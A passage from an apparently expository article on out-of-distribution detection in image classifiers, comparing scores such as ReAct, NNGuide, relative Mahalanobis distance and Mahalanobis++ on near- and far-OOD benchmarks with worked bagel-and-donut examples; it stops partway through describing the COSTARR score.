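Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the penultimate features of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and on photographs of unseen plants. The features had similar average values on ImageNet, but the averages were much more uneven on the plants, where a few were very high. Their method caps every feature at the 90th percentile of feature values from trained-class images, which limits how much any single feature can contribute, and then computes the energy score as usual. On the plants, this cut FPR@95 from 55.7% to 20.4%.

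The cap is less useful for lookalikes, as a small example shows. Suppose "bagel" has four features, each with a weight of 2, the cap is 1, and the detector uses the highest logit with a threshold of 5.

| Image | Feature values | Logit before the cap | Logit after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Donut | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Gravel | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

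The gravel passes at first because one feature has far too high a value, and the cap removes the excess. The donut has no unusually large feature, so the cap changes nothing. Sun and colleagues' mathematical analysis is consistent with this. They model the features as bell curves cut off at zero, and find that the cap helps more when the features of unseen images vary more and have more extreme high values than those of trained classes.

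ASH (activation shaping) sets the smaller activations to zero and rescales or simplifies the rest. An image from a trained class presumably keeps the strong activations that support its label, while an unrelated image loses more of the activations that support its predicted label. An image of a donut would keep most of the activations that an image of a bagel keeps.

Contamination complicates the comparison by limiting how high the near figures can go. If 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard show a trained class, a detector that perfectly separates trained from unseen objects will have an AUROC of about 79% on that set, because it should score those images like any other trained-class images. Averaging that with 100% on NINCO gives about 90%. A weaker detector could in principle exceed this by overlooking trained objects. ASH closes about a sixth of the gap between MSP and 90% on near images,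 and about 70% of the gap between MSP and 100% on far images, so progress is still very uneven.

The pattern also depends on the network. On the transformer ViT-B/16, ASH scores 53.2% on near images and 51.6% on far ones, both close to guessing, and ReAct does worse than MSP on both. Mahalanobis distance improves on MSP by similar amounts on near and far images with ViT-B/16. With a similar transformer on NINCO, however, it barely helped with most of the closest lookalikes.

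### A fox between cats and dogs

In the ResNet-50 results, nearest neighbours do better than MSP on far images but worse on near ones. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) explains this with the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. In this example, the fox falls in a narrow gap between the two classes in feature space.

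Distance works badly in the gap between the classes because the fox is close to both cats and dogs. The score treats the training images as one cloud and ignores the boundary between the classes. Classifier confidence depends on that boundary and is low near it, where the two logits are similar. Far outside both classes, distance works better because it is large there, while the classifier may be very confident, as Hein and colleagues proved.

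Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two kinds of score:

S(x) = S_base(x) × (1/k) Σ_i s_i · sim(z_i, z)

S_base is a classifier score, by default the energy score. The sum runs over k training images, normally ten. Training image i has features z_i and classifier score s_i, and sim is the cosine similarity between z_i and the new image's features z. The method picks the training images with the highest s_i · sim(z_i, z), so it favours neighbours that the classifier labels confidently. To save time, it searches only 1% of the training set.

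In the following made-up example, all the neighbours have an energy score of 10:

| Image | Energy score | Similarity to neighbours | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Fox | 5 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Gravel | 10 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Wolf | 9 | 0.94 | 84.6 |

The energy score alone cannot separate the gravel from the cat, and similarity alone barely separates the fox. Multiplying the two scores separates both. But the wolf looks like a dog and not at all like a cat, so it lies well inside the dog region, with high confidence and close neighbours. Most near-OOD lookalikes, such as donuts and fur seals, are closer to the wolf's case than to the fox's, which may be why NNGuide gains only 1.5 points on near images.

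Park and colleagues' account fits ResNet-50 better than ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, nearest neighbours score 73.9% on near-OOD images, slightly above MSP and well above the energy score at 62.4%, so classifier confidence is not always better than nearest neighbours at fine distinctions.

Papers differ on which datasets count as near-OOD and which as far-OOD. Park and colleagues note that there is no strict criterion, and follow an earlier classification that counts the iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O as near-OOD. Shin and Kim count both as far-OOD. A detector can therefore be credited with good near-OOD detection in one paper for results that another paper would class as far-OOD.

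### New classes in a familiar style

If the unseen images come from another collection, a detector may be reacting to their style. To reduce this effect, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set of 31,807 images from 637 unseen classes in ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. They excluded every class above or below a trained class in WordNet's tree, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the trained ones and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images.

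Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table compares seven of the detectors on the new set and on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different collection.

| AUROC, % | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Highest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 |

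ASH's 5.5-point lead over MSP disappears on ImageNet-OOD. The best of the nine methods, a score based on cosine similarity, reached 80.7%, less than a point above MSP. ReAct did worse than MSP even on OpenImage-O, which it did not do with ResNet-50, so its settings may not suit some of the other networks.

Style may explain the lost gains, but the classes in ImageNet-OOD may also be closer to the trained ones. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of trained classes. They measured how far each image was from its closest ImageNet-1K image, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They then compared groups of images at similar distances. The energy score, ViM and ReAct were all better at flagging the renditions than the photographs of new classes.

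A detector meant to find new classes should accept a cartoon of a bagel, if bagels were a trained class, and flag a photograph of an unseen class such as a donut. When Yang and colleagues compared renditions of trained classes directly with photographs of unseen ones, the rendition got the more familiar score only 35% of the time with ReAct and 36% with ViM. With MSP, the figure was 48%, about the same as guessing.

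Even a simple zoom can have this effect. ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and with 98% confidence after Yang and colleagues enlarged it. MSP still ranked the enlarged picture as more familiar than 95% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but its ReAct ranking fell from above 99% of those images to above only 61%.

They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. Every image is equally unfamiliar to such a network, so AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred images as unfamiliar and accept noisy ones. Part of the detectors' response to image quality therefore does not depend on what the network has learned.

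The highest logit did slightly better than MSP for a different reason. The two scores ranked the unseen images almost identically, but the highest logit rated misclassified images from trained classes as more familiar than MSP did. This test counts accepting those images as a success, even though it doesn't help detect an unseen object such as a donut.

ImageNet-OOD does not cover the hardest cases. Yang and colleagues left out pairs that people can hardly tell apart, such as violin and viola. They also left out all living things, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent, so the dataset provides no direct evidence about fur seals. Results on it do show that recent improvements to detectors help little when photographs of new objects have a familiar style, even if a person can tell those objects from the trained classes.

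### Stripes and other cases in between

Some images contain no object from any trained class but share a pattern with one. Bitterwolf and colleagues' striped images consist of 4 to 20 horizontal bands in random colours. They contain no zebras, unlike many photographs in the texture class "striped". A ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted 60.5% of the striped images with MSP and 87.5% with Mahalanobis distance. With MSP it accepted no plain black or white images, so the stripes themselves must matter. A feature that helps the network recognise zebras might respond to them, for example.

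Natural textures can be similarly difficult. ReAct, which caps the features, cut the error on iNaturalist plants by 35 percentage points, but on textures only from 53.7% to 47.3%. About a quarter of the texture images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked showed a trained class, which explains some of the difficulty. Shin and Kim's method, which looks for deviations from the predicted class, is also weaker on textures than on plants. They attribute this to close-ups that contain no object or scene.

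Such images combine features of both failures, and so do the wood pellets that a detector accepted as almonds. The table describes the clearer cases of each failure.

| | Near-OOD, such as a donut | Far-OOD, such as noise or gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the error | The object has most of the features of one trained class | The logits grow outside the training range, or a few features react too strongly |
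| Features activated | Much the same as for the predicted class | Few of those typical of the predicted class, or an unusual combination |
| Useful signal | Small deviations from the predicted class | Weak or outsized activations, or distance from all the training images |
| Typical remedy | Closer comparison with the predicted class, or examples or names of lookalikes | Capping features, adding a distance score or training on noise |

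## Whether the classifier's features can separate the two classes

When a detector accepts a fur seal as a sea lion, the photograph may not show the difference, or the difference may get lost between the pixels and the score. Four questions separate these possibilities:

1. Does the image contain the difference between the two classes?
2. Do the penultimate features keep it?
3. Does the last layer use it?
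4. Can a detector find it without examples of the unseen class?

The remedy depends on where the difference between the two classes is lost. If the photograph doesn't show it, only another photograph or outside information can help. If the photograph shows it but the features don't preserve it, any new score computed from those features will fail too, and the developer has to retrain the network. If the features preserve it but the last layer doesn't use it, a score computed directly from the features may be enough.

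### Whether the photograph shows the difference

Most of the fur seal photographs in NINCO contain enough information to identify the animal. When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave them to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, it labelled 92% of them "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion". So the detectors that accepted nearly all of these images did not fail because the images lacked information.

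The transformer may have relied partly on the rocks and water around the animals, since photographs of one species often share a setting. It was also trained on labelled examples of fur seals. Its success shows that a network can learn the distinction, but one trained on only 1,000 classes, none of them fur seals, may not have.

Some images could show either the unseen class or a trained class. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every detector makes some errors when the classes overlap in this way.

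Suppose, for example, that 20% of burrito photographs and 20% of quesadilla photographs show a folded tortilla with a hidden filling, and that these look the same in both classes. The best possible detector scores the clear burritos highest, the folded tortillas lower and the clear quesadillas lowest, which gives an AUROC of 98%. But to accept 95% of the burritos, it must accept three quarters of the folded burritos. It then also accepts three quarters of the folded quesadillas, so its FPR@95 is 15%, which no other score can reduce.

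### How the labels shape the features

Li and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on three classes of CIFAR-10: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of the test images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs, an unseen class, with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Fur alone is enough to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so training did little to favour features that distinguish cats from dogs.

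The experiment does not prove that the features contained no difference between the two classes. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the features, and Mahalanobis distance can miss a difference that another score would detect.

Long, Zhang and colleagues tested the influence of labels more directly in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They used DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles, such as paintings and quick sketches, with each picture labelled by both object and style. They trained some networks to name 300 kinds of object and others to name five styles. Then they tested 15 detectors on 50 new kinds of object in the familiar styles. AUROC was between 63% and 76% on the networks trained to name objects, and between 49% and 53% on those trained to name styles. Since both groups of networks were trained on the same pictures, the difference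 must come from the labels.

A second experiment varied how fine the labels were. Long and colleagues chose 100 dog breeds at random from ImageNet-1K. One group of networks learned all 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", along with 99 classes of other things. Another group learned each breed as a separate class. The unseen images showed either 26 other breeds or 20 kinds of non-dog objects.

| AUROC, % | One "dog" class and 99 others | 100 separate breeds |
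|---|---|---|
| Unseen breeds, MSP | 51.4 | 74.0 |
| Unseen breeds, energy | 52.2 | 76.2 |
| Unseen breeds, nearest neighbours | 50.3 | 75.4 |
| Unseen objects, MSP | 81.1 | 95.2 |
| Unseen objects, energy | 80.7 | 97.8 |
| Unseen objects, nearest neighbours | 74.7 | 98.0 |

When the classifier had a single dog class, all 15 detectors were within about 3 points of guessing on the unseen breeds. When it had a separate class for each trained breed, 13 of the 15 had an AUROC between 71% and 77%. In a plot of the features, most of the unseen breeds then lay in the gaps between the trained ones, like the fox between the cats and the dogs.

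If the trained class is "dog", a classifier is correct to accept an unseen breed such as a husky. The results near 50% are therefore not errors, but they show that a network trained on coarse labels need not learn the features that distinguish breeds. Similarly, a canteen's classifier with one class for bagels and others for soup and salad doesn't need a feature for the crust. It will probably be worse at rejecting donuts than a classifier that also has to recognise several kinds of bread roll. Consistent with this, Lang and colleagues found that finer labels improved detection on birds and insects.

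The gains on unseen objects are harder to interpret because the networks in the right-hand column were trained only on dogs, so any other object was far from all of their classes.

### Oracle tests on the features

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the features can separate trained classes from unseen ones. They froze trained networks, collected the penultimate features of images from both groups, and trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. They then tested it on other images from the same groups. They call the classifier an oracle because it learns from labelled examples of the unseen classes, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

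Li and colleagues ran this test on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The unseen images came from a set of textures, the iNaturalist plants and ImageNet-OOD. On the difficult sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the unseen images from the trained ones. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% "irreducible error", and argue that no score based on these features can remove it.

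This error falls only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes and training methods on ImageNet-OOD. The largest was a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2, which learns features from a very large collection of unlabelled images. With this network, the oracle's error was still over 5%, although the classes in ImageNet-OOD were chosen so that people can tell them apart from the trained ones.

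Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is limited to one flat boundary. Suppose that on a single feature cats lie around −2, dogs around +2 and foxes around 0. No single cut-off separates the foxes from both other animals, but the distance to the nearest class mean does. With hundreds of features, a flat boundary has many more ways to separate the classes, so the oracle's error is a reasonable estimate of what the features have lost, though not a proven limit.

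Long and colleagues ran a similar test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained the linear classifier on half of each test set and an equal number of ImageNet images, and compared it with ten post-hoc detectors.

| AUROC, % | Best of ten detectors | Linear classifier with examples |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| Textures | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.8 | 97.1 |
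| NINCO | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| SSB-hard | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.9 | 66.5 |

The gap is small on the far-OOD sets at the top of the table and large on the two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard. Long and colleagues conclude that the features contain a difference that the detectors miss, and that SSB-hard in particular deserves more research.

The linear classifier relied partly on differences other than those between trained and unseen classes. So many SSB-hard images show a trained class that even a perfect detector of unseen classes would have an AUROC of only about 79% there. The linear classifier reached 96.8% because it learned from its examples which images belong to SSB-hard, whether or not they show a trained class. It also did better than guessing on ImageNet-V2, which has no unseen classes to detect because it consists of newer photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

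NINCO is free of this contamination, so the linear classifier's 8.4-point lead there is better evidence that the features contain more information than the detectors use. But NINCO's photographs come from other collections, and some of the lead may come from differences in their style. The lead is also an average over 64 classes, so we can't tell from it whether the features separate fur seals from sea lions. Testing that would require training the linear classifier on just those two animals.

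Long and colleagues also repeated the test with coarser labels, merging the ImageNet-1K classes in each parent category and training the network on the merged classes. The linear classifier and the best detector both got worse, so coarse labels reduce the information in the features as well as detection performance.

### What earlier training on more classes changes

If fine labels produce better features, a network pretrained on the roughly 21,800 classes of ImageNet-21K should have an advantage even after retraining on only 1,000. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this pretraining cut one vision transformer's mean FPR@95 on NINCO from 60.0% to 27.5% with Mahalanobis distance, and from 69.5% to 51.9% with MSP.

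They suggest that pretraining both makes the network more accurate on its trained classes, which improves scores such as MSP, and gives detectors more useful features. Accuracy alone cannot explain the results. A ResNet variant called BiT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, was only 82.3% accurate, less than most networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Yet with ViM, its mean error was 40.7%, lower than any ImageNet-1K-only network achieved with any score.

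However, more data does not always improve the features. The table compares several kinds of pretraining, all followed by final training on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Pretraining data | Accuracy, % | MSP, mean FPR@95 | Mahalanobis, mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 81.1 | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B, DeiT3 training method | ImageNet-21K | 86.7 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
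| ViT-B, CLIP | captioned images | 86.2 | 64.9 | 55.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | none | 84.9 | 66.8 | 68.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 86.8 | 63.2 | 87.4 |

The networks in the second and third rows have the same size and pretraining data but different training methods, and with Mahalanobis distance one has almost twice the error of the other. Pretraining EfficientNet on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection than ImageNet-21K, improved its accuracy but made Mahalanobis distance perform far worse. A developer therefore cannot judge a network's features by its accuracy or by how much data it was trained on.

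The gain from ImageNet-21K might have a trivial explanation. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 55 also appear in ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained network may simply recognise them. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by calculating the results separately for the other nine classes. These are the mean errors with Mahalanobis distance, without and with pretraining, for three of their networks:

| FPR@95, % | 55 classes also in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes not in it |
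|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.6 → 26.8 | 56.6 → 31.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 66.8 → 52.6 | 59.3 → 31.0 |
| Swin-B, another transformer | 64.7 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 40.1 |

The classes from the pretraining set gained about 9 points more than the others on ViT-B, but gained less than the others on the other two networks. Nine classes are too few for firm conclusions, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups differ in difficulty. Still, pretraining seems to produce features that are more useful in general, as in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra classes. The results do not suggest that it helps mainly by showing the network the unseen classes in advance.

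This general benefit did not extend to the closest lookalikes. ImageNet-21K contains both fur seals and doughnuts, but the pretrained ViT-B with Mahalanobis distance still accepted most images of both. The final training on 1,000 classes may have erased the distinction from the features, since it no longer served a purpose. Or the features may still contain it in a form that Mahalanobis distance cannot detect. An oracle test on the fur seals, before and after the final training, could show which explanation is correct.

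### What the last layer leaves out

The last layer computes its logits from the penultimate features, so if those features don't distinguish the two classes, the logits can't either. Li and colleagues point out that scores based on logits therefore fail wherever the features overlap. Even when the features do differ, the last layer can discard the difference.

ResNet-50 unavoidably loses some of the information in its features when it converts them to class probabilities. On ImageNet-1K, it maps 2,048 penultimate features to 1,000 logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and 999 of these differences determine all the others. The features can therefore change in at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 independent directions without changing any probability. If the features of a donut image differ from those of a bagel image only in these directions, both images get the same maximum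 softmax probability (MSP). ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so it may have no such direction, although some directions may affect the probabilities very little.

Long and colleagues give a theory of which differences the last layer comes to ignore. They consider a linear classifier whose inputs form one bell-shaped cloud per class, all with the same shape, and they look at the differences between the class means μ_1, …, μ_k. Every combination of these differences belongs to what they call the semantic difference space:

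S = span(μ_1 − μ_2, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k)

In a direction outside S, all the trained classes have the same mean. For such a direction j, they show that the slope of the training loss with respect to the weight of class i is

Cov(p_i, x_j) + λ W_ij

where p_i is the probability of class i, x_j is the input in direction j and λ is the strength of weight decay. They assume that the covariance never has the opposite sign to the weight, which is plausible because a positive weight makes the probability of the class rise with x_j. Both terms then push the weight towards zero, and over many training steps it disappears. Two classes that differ only outside S produce the same outputs, however large the difference is.

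Suppose a network has learned to classify bagels and pretzels, and two of its features measure ring shape and pinkness, each with a standard deviation of 1. The means are (4, 0) for bagels and (0, 0) for pretzels. Pinkness has the same mean in both classes, so its weight shrinks to zero. Iced donuts, with a mean of (4, 4), then get the same logits as bagels. Their average squared distance from the bagel mean is 18, compared with 2 for bagels, so Mahalanobis distance would detect most of them.

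The earlier sprinkles example was more extreme because the sprinkles feature was zero in every training image. Here the feature is active during training, but the last layer still learns to ignore it.

Long and colleagues confirmed the theory on artificial data with four classes in four dimensions. They tested three scores that depend on the classifier's output: MSP, the energy score and GradNorm, which uses gradients. The AUROCs were between 49% and 52% for unseen classes that differed from a trained class only outside S, or not at all, and between 73% and 80% for those that also differed inside S. A distance score would have easily detected some of the classes these scores missed, which were 4 standard deviations away from the trained class in each of two directions. The experiment therefore shows the limits of output-based scores, not of detection in general.

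The theory is also less certain for deep networks, where training shapes the features as well as the last layer. Long and colleagues extend their proof to non-linear models, but only by assuming that the inputs are independent of each other and that the model's response to each ignored input is constant within the region considered. They describe this as a conceptual extension of the linear case. Some newer detection scores try to use the features that the last layer ignores.

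### Finding the difference without examples

Mahalanobis distance uses all the features, so it avoids the information loss in the last layer. But most features don't help distinguish a particular unseen class from the trained ones, and their ordinary variation can hide the few that do.

Suppose the features are independent, and a donut differs from the bagel mean by 4 standard deviations in one feature but is like a bagel in all the others. We consider only the distance to the bagel mean.

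| Features used in the distance | AUROC, % | FPR@95, % |
|---|---|---|
| only the one that differs | 99.5 | 2 |
| 100, including that one | 77 | 71 |
| 1,000, including that one | 60 | 90 |

The difference adds 16 to the donut's squared distance in every row. With one feature, a bagel's squared distance is usually below 4, so the extra 16 is obvious. With 1,000 features, a bagel's squared distance is around 1,000 and typically varies by about 45 from one photograph to the next, so an extra 16 is hard to detect.

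Li and colleagues measured how much this effect harms real detectors. They pooled the features of trained and unseen images and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. They then computed Mahalanobis distance in only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points across the four networks from the oracle test. On the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

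This selection uses the unseen images both to find the directions and to choose how many to keep. A developer without those images can't rely on directions chosen for other unseen classes, because the useful directions depend on what the unseen objects are. Pinkness, for example, may help detect a donut but not a fur seal. Li and colleagues found that, on the small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it much worse on textures and plants.

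Some detectors, such as ViM, try to choose the directions from the training images alone. Relative Mahalanobis distance instead subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the training images, which cancels much of the variation unrelated to class. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that neither method improved noticeably on ordinary Mahalanobis distance for the vision transformers, and some results were worse. Both did better on the ResNets, but not as well as choosing the directions using the unseen images.

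Describing the trained classes more accurately does not solve the problem either. Using a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all features as equally variable and unrelated. As the fit to the training images worsened, detection steadily improved. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case with an image generator whose exact probabilities they knew. They briefly trained a second generator on samples from the first. The rough copy's probabilities separated photographs of celebrities from the first generator's images with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the exact probabilities.

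A single-feature example from Li and colleagues shows how this can happen. The feature's values follow a bell curve centred on 0 for trained images and on 2 for unseen images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the detector models the trained images correctly and scores each image by its density under the model, the AUROC is 85.5%. If we move the model's centre far to the left, it describes the trained images very badly, but the AUROC rises to 92.1% because lower values now always score as more familiar. The wrong model does better only because the unseen images happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the correct model's would still be 85.5%.

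### Why no detector is guaranteed to beat chance

Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off affects every detector. If the unseen images can be anything, then for any score there is some population of them on which that score does no better than guessing, even if the detector is given the exact probability of every image from the trained classes.

The proof relies on a score reducing each image to one number. Let P be the distribution of trained-class images and φ(x) the score of image x.

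1. Many different images share the same score. (The proof requires this to be true for more than a negligible part of P.)
2. Build a new distribution Q that contains the same proportion of images at each score as P, but a different selection of images within at least some of the scores.
3. Q is a different distribution from P, but φ(x) is distributed in exactly the same way under both.
4. Any threshold therefore accepts the same share of images from Q as from P, and the AUROC is 50%.

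In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, P is a round cloud of points in two dimensions and the score is the logarithm of the density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. They build one Q by moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, so the scores stay the same even though the points no longer form a cloud.

The theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible alternative, but most of those alternatives may not matter in practice, so it does not prove that donuts are undetectable. Every point on the diagonal line is also a point that the cloud could have produced. The equivalent for a classifier might be a camera that sends only images of a narrow selection of ordinary bagels, such as those lying on their left side. Mathematically, that is a new distribution, but nobody would want the detector to reject those bagels.

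Zhang and colleagues describe two situations in which good detection remains possible. In one, the trained and unseen classes share no images, as is probably true of bagels and clearly iced donuts. A perfect model of the trained classes would then give every donut image zero probability and every bagel image a higher probability, so its AUROC would be 100% without any examples of donuts.

Even a small error in the model can spoil this result. Suppose there are a million equally likely images of trained classes and 10,000 images of donuts. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the donuts gives each donut image a probability of one in a million and each trained-class image only 0.99 in a million. It then scores every donut as more familiar than every bagel.

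The other possibility is to assume something about the unseen images. If a developer knows their distribution q(x) as well as the distribution p(x) of the trained classes, the best score is the likelihood ratio

p(x) / q(x)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other score detects more of the unseen images than this ratio at the same rate of false alarms. For a bakery, q could describe donuts. The ratio would then favour the features that separate donuts from bagels, as Li and colleagues' selection of directions did using the unseen images themselves. In practice a developer has to estimate q, for instance from example photographs or from the names of the classes that might appear. A ratio built for donuts is also somewhat worse at detecting other objects, so it might miss a croissant more easily than before.

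## Detection scores that examine the predicted class more closely

A developer without examples or names of the unseen classes can still make better use of the trained ones. Once the classifier has labelled an image "bagel", a detector can check whether the image is a typical bagel. Softmax confidence doesn't measure this, since a donut may be far more like a bagel than like a pretzel and still be an unusual bagel.

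Mahalanobis distance already makes this kind of comparison, but irrelevant features can hide the few that matter. Several newer scores are meant to correct this by changing which deviations count.

### Subtracting the distance to all training images

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance, which measures how unusual the image is among all the training images:

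d_k(x) = (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

d_0(x) = (f(x) − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_0)

Relative Mahalanobis score(x) = −[min_k d_k(x) − d_0(x)]

Here μ_0 and Σ_0 are the mean and covariance of all the training images, ignoring their labels. If an odd background makes an image unusual for every class, both distances rise by about the same amount, so their difference barely changes.

If the features follow bell curves, the score is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, up to a constant and a factor of two. The ratio is the image's probability under the nearest class divided by its probability under the training images as a whole. The distribution of all the training images stands in for the distribution of unseen images, which the developer doesn't know.

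To see why this helps with near-OOD images, Ren and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the unseen data, and split the Mahalanobis distance into independent directions. The unseen images were clearly further from the class means only in the 120 directions where the features varied most. Trained and unseen images had similar distances in the other directions, which still made up much of the total. Subtracting d_0 reduced their contribution almost to zero, and AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%. Using only the top 76 directions of the ordinary distance gave 79.7%, but choosing that number required the unseen images.

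In a simulation, two trained classes differ in only one of 1,024 features, and the unseen objects lie 8 standard deviations beyond the nearest class mean in that feature. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance detects them with an AUROC of 83.1%, and relative Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 100%.

The result depends on the direction in which the unseen objects differ from the trained classes. If all the trained classes have the same mean in some direction, the subtraction cancels that direction, even when it is the one that distinguishes the unseen class. Pinkness was such a feature in the earlier classifier of bagels and pretzels. Iced donuts had an average squared distance of 18 from the bagel mean, and bagels had 2. With equal numbers of bagels and pretzels in training, the average squared distances to the overall mean are also 18 and 2. The difference averages zero for both, so relative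 Mahalanobis distance can't separate iced donuts from bagels.

The gains on real images are uneven. On two CIFAR tests with networks trained from scratch, the relative score beat MSP by less than a point. On a vision transformer that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse than the ordinary distance (93.1% against 94.4%). They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that don't help separate the classes. On the ImageNet near-OOD sets, Shin and Kim report an increase from 55.4% to 76.7% with ResNet-50, but only from 79.0% to 80.0% with ViT-B/16.

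*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead and reports near-OOD gains with a ResNet-18 for both the ordinary and the relative distance.

### Giving every feature vector the same length

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced many failures of Mahalanobis distance to the length of the feature vector. If the features of a class followed a bell curve in about a thousand dimensions, all its images would have vectors of nearly the same length. In the SwinV2-B transformer, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Images with short vectors got small distances whether or not they belonged to a trained class, so the detector accepted many unseen objects.

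Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distance:

f̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

An image with feature values 6 and 8 has a feature vector of length 10, and dividing by that length gives 0.6 and 0.8. An image with values 3 and 4 gives the same result, so only the proportions between features matter.

This also explains why Mahalanobis distance sometimes accepts black and single-colour images. Such images activate the network weakly, so they produce short vectors. On three networks, the ordinary distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 synthetic tests published with NINCO, while the normalised version failed none.

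The table gives some of the results on the NINCO photographs.

| FPR@95 on NINCO, % | Ordinary | Ordinary, normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2 | 31.3 | 48.2 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 21.4 |
| ViT-B, the type that did best in the first NINCO tests | 31.3 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 37.1 |
| Mean of 44 networks | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |

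Normalisation could improve results for the transformer in the third row only slightly, because its feature lengths already fit the method's assumptions. Averaged over all 44 networks, the relative score is better than the ordinary score before normalisation but not after. Part of what the subtraction cancels may therefore be differences in feature length.

Normalisation corrects a poor description of the trained classes, but it does not by itself identify what separates a donut from a bagel. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the normalised score with EVA02-L, and it still accepted almost two thirds of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

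*MahaVar* (2026) also uses the distances to the other classes. A bagel should be much closer to the bagel mean than to any other class mean, so a smaller gap can reveal an unseen object even when the smallest distance looks normal. This should help more with an object between several classes, like the fox between cats and dogs, than with a donut.

### Features that small weights hide

According to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features and overlook new ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues propose the attenuation hypothesis to explain this. In the networks they examined, every feature had a large weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for many others. The small weights keep a feature that matters for ice cream from disturbing the bagel logit, which helps the classifier tell its trained classes apart. But they also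 keep an unseen object's unexpected features from having much effect on the predicted class's logit.

Their score, COSTARR, therefore looks at the features both before and after weighting:

1. Take the features f(x) and the predicted class c.
2. Multiply each feature by its weight for class c. The sum of these products, plus a constant, is the logit.
3. Join the features and the products into one list, twice as long as the original.
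4. Compute the cosine similarity between this list and the average list for class c, using only training images that the network labelled correctly. Rescale the similarity to run from 0 to 1.
5. Multiply the result by the predicted class's logit, also rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the range of logits for correctly labelled training images.

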